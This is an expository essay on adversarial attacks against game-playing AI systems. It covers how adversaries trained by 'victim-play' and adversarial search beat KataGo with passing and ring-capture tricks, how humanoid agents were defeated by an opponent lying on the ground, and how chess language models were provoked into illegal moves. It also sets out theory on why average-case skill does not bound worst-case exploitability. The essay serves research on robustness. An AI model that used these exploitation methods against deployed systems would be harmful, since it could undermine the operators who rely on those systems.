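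Wang and colleagues estimate that at 800 visits this victim was at least as strong as a top-200 professional, and possibly superhuman. It is less clear how the attacker won. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, complained that the paper does not describe the exploit at all. The attacker may therefore have won some games by playing good Go.

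### How an attacker gets its first wins

Training in stages against progressively harder opponents is called a *curriculum*. Wang and colleagues varied the victim's checkpoint and its amount of search, moving to a harder victim whenever the adversary's win rate passed a set threshold. The adversary that exploits ring-shaped groups trained first against an early KataGo checkpoint with no search, then against later checkpoints up to the strongest network then available, and finally against increasing amounts of search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

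Such a curriculum seems to work because the weak victims give the adversary a steady supply of wins, from which it gains some skill at the game, so it is no longer playing at random when it meets a strong victim. The adversary does not seem to succeed by learning a weakness that the early and late checkpoints share. A strategy that beat an early checkpoint did not carry over well to later ones. The strategy that eventually beat the strongest network also worked on a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on the early one. The adversary therefore had to change its strategy during training.

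The adversary can also learn from games it loses. KataGo's network has additional outputs that predict, among other things, the opponent's next move and which player will own each point of the board at the end. A 19×19 board has 361 points, so even a lost game provides 361 small results that the network can learn to predict. Wang and colleagues built their adversary on the same design and credit these extra predictions with helping it learn from defeats.

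A better model of the victim also makes wins more likely. Wang and colleagues, like Timbers and colleagues, therefore used the victim's own network to predict its replies in the adversary's search. In most of their experiments, they used only the network's move probabilities, without simulating the victim's search. Simulating the full search was more accurate, but it multiplied the compute needed for training by the number of visits the victim used.

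All this requires access that an attacker may not have. KataGo's developers publish its entire training history, and anyone who runs the program can reduce its search. If a company offered only its final model at full strength and limited the number of games, an attacker could not build such a curriculum directly. Training the victim against a varied population of opponents can also delay the first exploit. Timbers and colleagues suggest that limited access may make it unrealistic for an attacker to probe an agent, in which case ordinary results matter more. An attacker could still practise on a similar public program and hope that the exploit carries over. This has worked in Go, where a human expert used the attack learned from KataGo to beat another program, Leela Zero.

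Human experts are naturally protected in this way. A professional may well have blind spots as bad as KataGo's, but an attacker can't start with a weaker version of that professional, play a million games, or erase the professional's memory of each one.

### Draws in correspondence chess

The best evidence that strong play leaves little to exploit may come from correspondence chess. Players have days for each move, and the international federation lets them analyse positions with chess engines. The correspondence grandmaster Nickel (2025) reports in *Not all draws are the same* that about 98% of games in many tournaments now end in a draw. Ordinary tiebreaks can hardly separate the players, so organisers are testing a scoring system that distinguishes between kinds of draw.

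The change has been large. Hans Berliner won the 5th world championship with twelve more wins than losses. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning the 32nd with two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Some strong events now finish without a win.

Players could once beat opponents who used engines by finding something the engines had misjudged. In one of Edwards's games, the engines of the time rated highly a well-known line that won a pawn, but the other side could hold the resulting endgame by blocking the dark squares. Edwards chose a different rook move, which led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines to calculate. Edwards thinks that newer engines based on neural networks have corrected most such errors, and that the remaining chance of winning lies in slow manoeuvring in fixed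 positions, with plans too long for an engine to calculate.

Games between people playing without engines show the same trend more weakly. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote that a game played properly by both sides ought to be a draw. In his 1886 title match, 75% of the games had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five championship matches. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) attributes the difference to modern players being more skilled and making far fewer mistakes.

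A 98% draw rate among motivated opponents with days per move is good evidence that easy mistakes have become rare, but weaker evidence that a deliberate attack would fail. These players try to win by choosing good moves, and both sides check their moves with much the same engines. If those engines all misevaluated some type of position, a player would have little reason to aim for it, since their own engine would make the same error. A player can also stop relying on an engine that seems wrong, while a frozen program keeps using the same evaluations.

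Chess is also more forgiving than Go. If the starting position is a draw, as most experts believe, a player can make many small concessions without losing. In Go, which has no draws, one mistake can change the result.

The argument would be more convincing if someone had tried hard to train an adversary against a top chess engine such as Stockfish and failed. No such attempt seems to have been published. Wang and colleagues left other games to future work and acknowledged that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

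### OpenAI Five against the public

In 2019, OpenAI let the public try to beat OpenAI Five, a very strong program that played a restricted version of Dota 2. In this video game, two teams of five fight over a map. The program's training included about 45,000 years of game time, with 80% of the games against its current version and 20% against older ones. On 13 April it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OG had tried to exploit the program's weaknesses, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*.

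OpenAI opened the program to anyone who wanted to play from 18 to 21 April, because a single match is little evidence of how it handles unusual opponents. OpenAI (2019) announced this as a test of how exploitable the program was, and admitted that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-against-one program. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. It lost 42 games to 29 teams.

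The 99.4% win rate includes 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, some before play began. Without those, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that one team won ten of the 42 games the bot lost. The event lasted 78 hours and a game of Dota 2 takes about 45 minutes, so this team can't have played many more than a hundred games and must have won roughly one in ten or better. Human teams as a whole won one in a hundred of the games they finished, so the overall win rate is a very poor measure of what that team could do.

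These wins may not have been exploits in the narrow sense. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, the 115 players who beat the program were very good at Dota 2, and 63% of them held the game's top rank. These results show no sign of the non-transitivity found in Go. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that players had worked together to catalogue the program's weaknesses but had found no exploits as easy to carry out as those that work on hand-written bots.

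Brockman's claim is about how much effort it takes to find an exploit, and it seems fair. But the search was short. The games against humans added up to 10.7 years of play by GamesBeat's count, about one four-thousandth of what the program played in training. Nobody in the event trained a program specifically to beat it. KataGo was in public use for three years without anyone finding its worst weakness, so three days without an easy exploit are not strong evidence that none existed.

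### Finding an exploit and using it

The LessWrong discussions are partly about who deserves credit for a win over KataGo. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* cited the human victories as evidence that strong players can beat the best programs. One commenter objected that a computer had found the strategy, using a training method like KataGo's and about 7 to 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The commenter said it would be borderline whether someone had really won if they beat Magnus Carlsen using what they had learned from querying a perfect simulation of him millions of times. The poster replied that chess players already prepare with computers, and that the score of a match does not depend on where a player's knowledge came from.

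A strong policy's few mistakes may make a weakness hard to find, but an attacker has to find it only once. Afterwards, people can use the exploit without a computer, as the experts who beat KataGo did. An experienced Go player commenting on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* thought people might even use it more flexibly than the adversary that discovered it, which seemed to have memorised particular sequences for setting up the ring and so did poorly against other programs.

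The commenters did not settle how hard the next weakness would be to find. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* raised two possibilities: KataGo's play might be sound apart from one or two faults that more training could fix, or it might have so many faults that a new adversary could always find another. In the first case, each repair should make the next attack much harder to find, and the few-mistakes argument would gradually come to hold for KataGo. In the second case, repairs would make the next attack hardly any harder to find.

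## Why a good average score does not limit the worst case

A policy can have a very high average score, or copy an expert's play perfectly, and still have a fault that lets an adversary win every game, because the adversary can choose which situations come up. A game with two moves is enough to show the arithmetic.

### A game with one rare move

The opponent moves first and chooses Left or Right. Left ends the game with a payoff of 0. After Right, the victim chooses either answer a, which earns it +0.2, or answer b, which earns it −1. The opponent's payoff is the negative of the victim's.

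A competent victim answers a, so Right costs the opponent 0.2 and good opponents avoid it. The game value is 0. Suppose that Right comes up once in 1,000 training games and that the victim answers b. The victim's average result is −0.001, while the best possible average against these opponents is +0.0002. The victim therefore loses only 0.0012 per game compared with the best policy, which most people would call near-optimal. An adversary who always plays Right makes that loss 1.2, since the victim now gets −1 in every game where answer a would have earned +0.2. (The victim's exploitability is 1 rather than 1.2, because a good opponent would choose Left against a victim who answers a.)

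Right is 1,000 times as frequent against the adversary as in training, and 1,000 × 0.0012 = 1.2. The same link holds in larger games. Let $\ell(s)$ be the average cost of the victim's choice in situation $s$, compared with the best choice there. Let $d_{\text{train}}(s)$ and $d_{\text{adv}}(s)$ be how often $s$ comes up in training and against the adversary. Then

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \sum_s d_{\text{adv}}(s)\,\ell(s) = \sum_s \frac{d_{\text{adv}}(s)}{d_{\text{train}}(s)}\; d_{\text{train}}(s)\,\ell(s) \;\le\; \left(\max_s \frac{d_{\text{adv}}(s)}{d_{\text{train}}(s)}\right) L_{\text{train}}$$

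The victim's loss against the adversary is at most its training loss times the largest ratio, over all situations, of how often a situation arises against the adversary to how often it arises in training. *Coverage* is good when this ratio is small for every adversary the victim might face. In the Left/Right game the bound is exact, because the victim can make a mistake in only one situation.

If Right never occurs in training, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound. Both answers then give the victim a training score of exactly 0, and more games of the same kind would never distinguish them.

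The victim can be safe without playing perfectly after Right. If it answers with *a* five times in six, its average result after Right is 5/6 × 0.2 − 1/6 × 1 = 0, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing Right.

| How often the victim answers a | Average result in training | Result if the opponent always plays Right | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | +0.0002 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Five times in six | 0 | 0 | 0 |
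| Half the time | −0.0004 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Never | −0.001 | −1 | −1 |

The training averages differ by 0.0012 at most, while the guarantees range from the best possible to the worst.

A real learner would soon master a game this small, since 10,000 training games would include about ten in which the opponent plays Right. The problem becomes serious when there are many rare moves. If the opponent had 1,000 different bad moves, each with its own correct answer, and played one of them once in 1,000 games, any particular one would come up about once in a million games. KataGo probably misjudged ring-shaped groups because its training games included too few of them.

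When the ratio is large, the average score does not indicate whether the policy will fail. The victim may still play well because it has generalised correctly from other situations or been lucky.

### What the data must cover

In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) worked out which data a learner needs to find an equilibrium from a fixed set of recorded games, without playing more. The learner does not know in advance what rewards the actions give or which states they lead to.

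With a single player, the data only needs to cover every situation and action that the optimal policy produces. The learner can assume that anything missing from the data is bad and avoid it. In a game, this caution is not enough because the opponent's choices can also lead to situations missing from the data.

Cui and Du prove this with two games that each last a single move. The row player wants a high number and the column player wants a low one.

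| | Column plays b1 | Column plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays a1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Row plays a2 | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

In game 1 the equilibrium is a1 against b1. The row player would drop from 0.25 to 0 by switching, and the column player would give up 0.5 instead of 0.25. In game 2 the equilibrium is a2 against b2, for similar reasons. Suppose the data contain any number of examples of every combination except a2 against b1. The data then include the equilibrium play of both games but are equally consistent with either game, so the learner cannot know which equilibrium to choose. If both players choose each action half the time, NashConv is 0.25 in both games, and no pair of policies gets below 0.25 in both.

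The data are missing cases where one player leaves the equilibrium and the other stays. Cui and Du therefore require *unilateral* coverage, which means the data must cover every pair of policies in which one player follows the equilibrium and the other does anything. The data need not cover pairs in which both players leave it. In the Left/Right game, for example, the data must include Right followed by the good answer a, but need not include Right followed by b. Cui and Du prove that no weaker condition of this kind is enough for every game.

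Unilateral coverage is also sufficient. Cui and Du's algorithm works backwards from the last move and keeps two estimates of every position, a deliberately low one for the player who wants a high score and a deliberately high one for the other. The safety margin in each estimate shrinks as the number of examples grows. At each position, the algorithm solves the small one-move game that these estimates define. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the NashConv of the resulting policies is at most of the order of

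$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{*}\, S A B H^3}{n}}$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of actions for each player, $H$ is the length of the game and $n$ is the number of recorded games. $C^*$ is again the frequency ratio: how often a situation comes up when one player deviates, divided by how often it comes up in the data. If the ratio is 1,000 times larger, the learner needs 1,000 times as many games for the same guarantee.

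Researchers still rely on unilateral coverage. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) repeats that covering only the equilibrium policies gives no guarantee, and *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) assumes unilateral coverage but does not use the deliberately cautious estimates. In *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) penalise policies that stray from a reference policy. This makes the error fall faster, in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, but still only under unilateral coverage. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) extends the condition to games where players also hold private information.

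Some games cannot be learned without this condition, but Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023) show in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* that a learner can often manage with less. If the data cover one deviation poorly but cover another that is nearly as profitable, the learner can use the second to estimate how much a deviating player could gain. They also replace the frequency ratio with a ratio of errors in the learner's value estimates, which is never larger than the frequency ratio and can be much smaller if the estimates generalise well. A learner may therefore be safe even in positions that are missing from its data.

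A Go program has a large advantage over the learner in these theorems because it knows the rules and can generate as many new games as its developers can pay for, starting from any position. The theorems therefore don't prove that KataGo had to have a serious weakness. They show which positions its training needed to reach, some of which don't arise when both sides play well.

### Copying an expert exactly

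A learner that copies an unexploitable player can still be exploitable. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) shows this for a coordinator that recommends an action to each member of a group, as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers. The learner sees an expert coordinator's recommendations and tries to make the same ones.

Let $J_i(\sigma)$ be agent $i$'s average total reward when everyone follows the recommendations of coordinator $\sigma$, and let $\sigma_E$ be the expert. The *value gap* is the most that any agent loses by having the learner in place of the expert:

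$$\max_i \big[J_i(\sigma_E) - J_i(\sigma)\big]$$

This assumes that everyone obeys. Drivers who know a better route may ignore the app, so Tang and colleagues also consider what an agent could gain by disobeying. If $J_i(\sigma, \phi_i)$ is agent $i$'s reward when it changes its actions by some rule $\phi_i$ and the others obey, the coordinator's *regret* is

$$R(\sigma) = \max_i \max_{\phi_i} \big[J_i(\sigma, \phi_i) - J_i(\sigma)\big]$$

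The *regret gap*, $R(\sigma) - R(\sigma_E)$, is how much greater the temptation to disobey is under the learner than under the expert. It equals the value gap when there is a single agent, but with several agents the value gap can be zero while the regret gap grows in proportion to the length of the game.

The proof uses a game of $H$ steps for two agents who always receive the same reward. Each has three actions, numbered 1, 2 and 3.

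1. At the start, if both agents play 1, the game follows a path that never pays anything. If agent 1 plays 2 while agent 2 plays 1, the game enters a side state instead.
2. From the side state, the same combination, 2 by agent 1 and 1 by agent 2, leads to a path that pays 1 at each of $H-2$ steps. If agent 2 plays 3 there, agent 1 cannot reach the paying path on its own.
3. The expert recommends 1 to both agents at the start and 3 to both in the side state. Neither agent can gain by disobeying alone, so the expert's regret is 0.
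4. The learner gives the same recommendations everywhere except in the side state, where it recommends 1 to both. The demonstrations never enter the side state, so the learner matches everything in them exactly. The value gap is 0, and would be 0 under any other reward function.
5. Agent 1 now disobeys by playing 2 at the start and 2 again in the side state. Agent 2 obeys and plays 1 both times. The game reaches the paying path, so the learner's regret is $H-2$, and so is the regret gap.

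More demonstrations would not help, because the expert never enters the side state. Tang and colleagues explain the failure by splitting the gain from disobeying into three parts:

$$J_i(\sigma,\phi_i) - J_i(\sigma) = \big[J_i(\sigma,\phi_i) - J_i(\sigma_E,\phi_i)\big] + \big[J_i(\sigma_E,\phi_i) - J_i(\sigma_E)\big] + \big[J_i(\sigma_E) - J_i(\sigma)\big]$$

The first bracket compares the learner with the expert after agent $i$ has disobeyed, so it depends on states that the demonstrations may not contain. The second is what the agent could gain by disobeying the expert, which the learner cannot control. The third is the agent's value gap, which good imitation makes small. In the example, the first bracket equals $H-2$ and the other two are zero.

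Both agents earn more when Agent 1 disobeys in this game, so the disobedience is not an attack. The example proves that the learner's recommendations are not an equilibrium, but it does not prove that an enemy could hurt anyone who follows them. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) gives a zero-sum game in which any learner that only watches the expert can end up far from equilibrium. If rewards are at most 1 per step and the discount factor is $\gamma$, the learner's NashConv is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Unlimited demonstrations do not help, and neither does knowing exactly where each action leads.

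In *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025) give a simpler zero-sum example with three states, very close to the Left/Right game. Player 2 chooses between a state where nothing happens and a state where the players must play a small guessing game. The guessing game favours player 1 if player 1 plays it well, so at equilibrium player 2 never chooses it. A learner that copies player 1 therefore never sees how the expert plays the guessing game and has to guess, which player 2 can exploit. Freihaut and colleagues call this deviation irrational because it would lose against the expert. Data that cover every sensible reply to the expert are not enough to protect the learner, since a reply that loses to the expert may do very well against an imperfect copy.

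### How rare states multiply a small copying error

If the expert does visit every state, imitation gives some protection. Suppose each state accounts for at least a fraction $\beta$ of the expert's time, the learner's average copying error is $\epsilon$, and one wrong step costs the expert at most $u$. Tang and colleagues prove that the regret gap is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{\epsilon\, u H}{\beta}$$

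and that some games reach this bound. The factor $1/\beta$ does the same work as the ratio of 1,000 in the Left/Right game. In long games it can be enormous, because the chance of reaching a particular state may shrink exponentially with the number of steps.

*Learning Equilibria from Data* refines this by considering only the states that a best response to the learner would visit. For a learner that copies the observed frequency of each action, its authors prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, NashConv is at most

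$$C\,\frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{S A \log^2(2S/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations, $A$ is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions and $C$ adds the largest frequency ratios for the two players. The proof reweights the learner's errors in the same way as the calculation for Left and Right. A rare state that no attacker would want to reach no longer weakens the guarantee. But $C$ depends on the best response to a policy that the learner has not produced yet, so nobody can calculate it from the demonstrations beforehand.

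The learner can avoid the ratio if it can ask the expert questions. Tang and colleagues propose a method that tries deviations, sees which states they lead to and asks what the expert would do there. Trying every deviation is impractical in a large game. The more efficient method in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* has one side follow the expert's policy while it explores the game for states that a deviating player could reach. The number of questions needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows only as $1/\varepsilon^2$, regardless of how the expert usually plays.

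Freihaut and colleagues tested this on a 3×3 grid where two players race to a goal square. The game has only 72 states, so exploitability is easy to calculate. A learner that only copied demonstrations stopped improving while its policy was still clearly exploitable, however many demonstrations it received. Learners that could ask the expert questions kept improving. The test favoured these learners because the researchers had computed the equilibrium and could use it to answer any question, whereas no such expert exists for Go.

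### When copying is enough

*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) identifies two conditions under which imitating an equilibrium expert is safe: the expert visits every state, and the learner exactly matches how often the expert takes each action in each state. The learner then has the same policy as the expert, so it is also at equilibrium. Both conditions are necessary. If the expert never visits some states, an example adapted from Tang and colleagues shows that the learner can be almost as far from equilibrium as the game allows.

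The learner must match the expert's actions as well as how often the expert visits each state. Bergerault and colleagues give a game with three states in which the expert and the learner each spend a third of their time in each state. But they take different actions to move between the states, so the expert earns an average of 2/3 per step while the learner earns −1.

In practice, a learner does not match the expert exactly, and even small errors can be dangerous when the expert visits every state. Bergerault and colleagues construct a game where the expert reaches the decisive state so late that it has little weight in the average. The learner can do the opposite of the expert there and still keep its copying error below any chosen level, but the opponent's best reply changes completely.

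It is also hard to work out how exploitable an imperfect copy must be. Bergerault and colleagues prove that calculating the smallest possible distance from equilibrium for a given matching error is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game, even if the rules and rewards are known. Their proof covers games that need not be zero-sum. Zero-sum games with a single simultaneous move are much easier to solve, so we can infer little from the result about how hard the calculation would be for them.

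There is one clear exception to the bad news. A policy is *dominant* if it is a best response to everything the other players might do. If every player's expert policy is dominant, a small copying error $\epsilon$ does guarantee a small gain from deviating. With $n$ players, none can gain more than

$$\frac{2n\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

For two players and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 400 times the copying error. This is large, but it does not depend on how rarely the expert visits any state, because a player who wants to exploit the learner can do no better than follow the expert's policy. That player therefore gains nothing by steering the game into unfamiliar states.

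The Left/Right game fails this test because, although answer a is dominant for the victim, Left is not dominant for the opponent, who does better with Right if the victim answers b often enough. Most competitive games probably fail in the same way. If every player did have a dominant policy, adversarial policies would be pointless, because no one could gain anything by studying a particular victim.

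Between these extremes, Bergerault and colleagues measure how far a player's best response can move when the other players' behaviour changes by $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits. If it moves by at most $\delta(\epsilon)$, the bound becomes

$$\frac{2n\epsilon + \delta(\epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

For dominant policies, $\delta$ is 0. At its maximum of 2, the bound is useless. The Left/Right game reaches this maximum if the expert's opponent always plays Left. A victim can then switch from a to b after Right without changing its play in any state the expert visits, but the opponent's best response jumps from Left to Right. Bergerault and colleagues suggest that rewarding players for some randomness would make best responses change more smoothly. It would also make players visit more states. In practice, $\delta$ is difficult to find for a game of realistic size.

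### Provoking chess models into illegal moves

The theorems prove that a gap between average and worst case can exist, but not that trained networks usually have one. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for such a gap in chess. They trained 24 networks of the kind used for language models, each with 86 million parameters, to continue lists of chess moves without being given the rules. They then tested whether an opponent who made only legal moves could provoke an illegal reply.

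On ordinary test games, between 99.75% and 99.98% of the moves made by the models trained on the largest data sets were legal. The adversary still got illegal replies from all 24 models.

Balogh and Jelasity started the games from 1,000 openings in each model's own training data, and the adversary played White. At each turn it checked all its legal moves and chose the one after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. As in the attacks on Go programs, this requires access to the model's probabilities, but it requires no training. For comparison, they also had White play at random or play the legal move to which the model gave the highest probability.

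The table shows the share of games in which each model eventually made an illegal move. Both models were trained only to predict the next part of a move.

| How White chose its moves | Trained on 10 million random games | Trained on 16 million human games | Trained on human games, tested after 60 random opening moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's most likely legal move | 17% | 29% | 35% |
| At random | 67% | 11% | 50% |
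| To provoke an illegal reply | 97% | 38–39% | 86% |

If a model made an illegal move 0.25% of the time, independently at each turn, we would expect at least one illegal move in about 17% of games in which it moves 75 times. The adversary's success rate against the model trained on random games is far higher.

The model trained on human games looks much safer at first. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that its sensible moves protected it by keeping the game close to positions in its training data. To test this, they started new games with random legal moves, which soon lead to positions that human players rarely reach. After 60 such moves, 30 by each side, the adversary's success rate more than doubled. The model's good record therefore depended partly on which positions came up, as we would expect if its training covered some positions poorly.

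More varied training data did not solve the problem. Random games contain far more varied positions than human games, but the adversary still beat the model trained on ten million random games almost every time. Chess has so many positions that even a very varied data set leaves most of them out. Larger data sets made the models harder to attack. However, many models also began to fail abruptly once a game lasted longer than any in their training data, so game length explains some of the adversary's wins.

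The test measures knowledge of the rules, not playing strength. These models do not search and are not near-optimal chess players. A developer could prevent every one of these failures by checking each move against the rules before playing it. No comparable check exists for legal but disastrous moves, which are the kind that matter in attacks on Go programs.

One of the other adversaries always played the legal move that the model considered least likely, in order to reach unfamiliar positions as fast as possible. Against the model trained on ten million random games, it succeeded 52% of the time, less often than random play. Unfamiliar positions gave the model more chances to go wrong, but an adversary that searched for the particular positions where the model would go wrong did much better.

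## Attacks on strong agents in simulated sports and Go

The chess models that made illegal moves were not good players, but researchers have also attacked agents that had trained for a long time against capable opponents. The first targets were agents in simulated sports, followed by a Go agent that was far better than any human.

### Humanoids that lose to an opponent lying on the ground

The victims in the experiments by Gleave and colleagues were simulated humanoid robots from an earlier project. They had trained by self-play, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each robot observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Other games include a penalty shoot-out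 and a form of sumo, in which a robot wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen.

The adversary trained with a standard reinforcement learning method for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the victims. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw, so the reward did not favor any particular way of winning.

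In You Shall Not Pass, the ordinary blocker stops the runner in 47% of games and the adversary does so in 86%. The adversary does this without standing up or touching the runner. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over.

To test whether any strange behaviour would confuse the runner, Gleave and colleagues used one opponent that moved at random and another that lay limp. Each won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, although they won as many as 30 to 50% in the penalty shoot-out. Most victims therefore coped with unfamiliar opponents that had not been optimised against them.

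The other test was to blindfold the runner. Gleave and colleagues replaced its information about the opponent with a fixed, typical starting position.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blindfolded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

A runner that cannot see its opponent does worse against an ordinary blocker but beats the adversary almost every time. The adversary must therefore win through what the runner sees, since a physical obstacle would also stop a runner that cannot see it.

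The attack worked less well in sumo, where an adversary that falls over loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but it won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less often than ordinary opponents did. It did badly when the wrestlers had four-legged "ant" bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary can manipulate a victim more when it controls more numbers that the victim observes. It controlled 24 with a humanoid body and 15 with an ant body. This explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two bodies is weak evidence, and a four-legged robot is presumably harder to topple anyway.

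These victims were among the best agents available for their games, but calling them near-optimal would be an exaggeration. They also chose actions directly from their networks, without search. In 2019, one could reasonably have argued that a really strong agent would not have such flaws.

### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested that reply on KataGo. They kept most of KataGo's training method but replaced self-play with what they call *victim-play*, in which the adversary plays all its games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learns only from positions where it is to move, because learning from the victim's turns would partly train it to imitate the victim.

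The search also had to change. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict its opponent's moves because the opponent is a copy of itself. An adversary that did this would predict the moves it would make itself and miss the victim's particular mistakes.

Suppose a trap wins the game (+1) if the victim ignores it and loses the game (−1) if the victim answers correctly. Ordinary search soon concentrates on the correct answer and values the trap at close to −1. If the victim's network ignores the trap 90% of the time, the trap's expected value against a victim that plays directly from that network is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

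*Adversarial MCTS* makes this correction inside the search tree. On the adversary's turns, it chooses moves by nearly the same formula as KataGo's search. On the victim's turns, it samples a move from the victim's policy network. The averages and visit counts include only finished games and positions where it is the adversary's turn. Using only the policy network underestimates a victim that searches. Another version avoids this by simulating the victim's full search, but it takes more compute.

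The adversary used 600 visits per move and a much smaller network than the one it attacked. Wang and colleagues found that its network needed about one forty-eighth as much computation to evaluate a position as KataGo's strongest 2022 network. The adversary did not need to be as good at Go as KataGo to beat it.

### The passing attack

The first adversary trained against a version of KataGo that played without search, and won 1,047 of 1,048 games. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor, which is the 0.13% mentioned earlier of the at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days used to train KataGo. The adversary played about 92,000 training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

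In a typical game, the adversary secures one corner and scatters dead stones across the rest of the board. KataGo then passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Automatic scoring does not remove the dead stones, so most of KataGo's territory does not count, and the adversary wins on the points from its corner.

KataGo's estimates in these games were badly wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 250 of them, and KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% and predicted a win by an average of 134.5 points, when it was one move away from losing by an average of 86.3. The adversary's network predicted the results almost perfectly, so the outcome was not too hard for a neural network to predict.

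In this attack, KataGo seems to have made a real mistake under the rules it was playing. Some people think the attack shows very little, because any human referee would have given KataGo the game. They suspect that KataGo passed because it was trained or configured to follow human custom. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off all of KataGo's options for human-style play, and that KataGo had trained under these rules and receives the rule set as an input.

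A better reason to discount the attack is that it depends on KataGo not searching. When KataGo examined just 8 positions per move (8 "visits"), the adversary's win rate fell to about 15%. The adversary's more compute-intensive search raised that to 88%, but it won only 8% of games when KataGo used 16 visits and none at 32. People normally run KataGo with hundreds of visits or more.

KataGo without search was also vulnerable to much cruder opponents. A program that placed stones at random around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White, mostly because of the komi. Without search, a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training lost every game to a program that played random legal moves. With 4 visits, both networks became much harder to beat with these attacks. The passing attack is therefore good evidence that a policy network of roughly professional strength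 can fail absurdly, but weak evidence about KataGo as people use it.

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory. The patched version was about as strong as the original, and the first adversary lost every game against it. They repeated the attack on the patched version to look for other weaknesses.

### The cyclic attack, move by move

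The second adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, or 14% of KataGo's training compute. Most of this was used to run KataGo's own search, because the later games were against a KataGo that searched deeply. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo trained on. A version saved after using 7.6% as much compute as KataGo's training already won 94% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

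A Go expert on the team described a typical game, in which the adversary had White and the patched KataGo had Black with 1,600 visits:

1. White opens with poor, non-standard moves. Before move 10, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human with Black would also have a large advantage.
2. At move 20, White starts to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead. Elsewhere White plays mostly near the edge and lets Black dominate the centre. The expert suspects that this helps later, since KataGo often leaves moves unanswered in areas where it is already strong.
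3. From move 74, White uses the "dead" stones to begin an encirclement. Black's stones around them loop back and connect to themselves in a ring, and for more than a hundred moves White gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
4. At move 189, Black can still save the ring and win by a huge margin. The expert thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might find a saving move. KataGo plays elsewhere, and the ring can no longer escape.
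5. The game goes on for another 109 moves, but Black has no way back.

Capturing the ring removes many of Black's stones at once and gives White the area they occupied, which outweighs everything Black gained earlier. In games like this, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until near the end, and often collapses just one move before the capture.

The patch could in principle have caused the weakness. It did cause a different one. In a *seki*, a local standoff where whoever moves first loses stones, the right move may be to pass, which the patched KataGo often couldn't do. Another adversary learned to exploit exactly that. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran the cyclic adversary against the original KataGo, with these results:

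| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are rough. With only 50 games, the true win rate at ten million visits could plausibly lie between about 58% and 84%. Wang and colleagues also sped up these games by splitting KataGo's search across many parallel threads, which tends to weaken play somewhat for a given number of visits.

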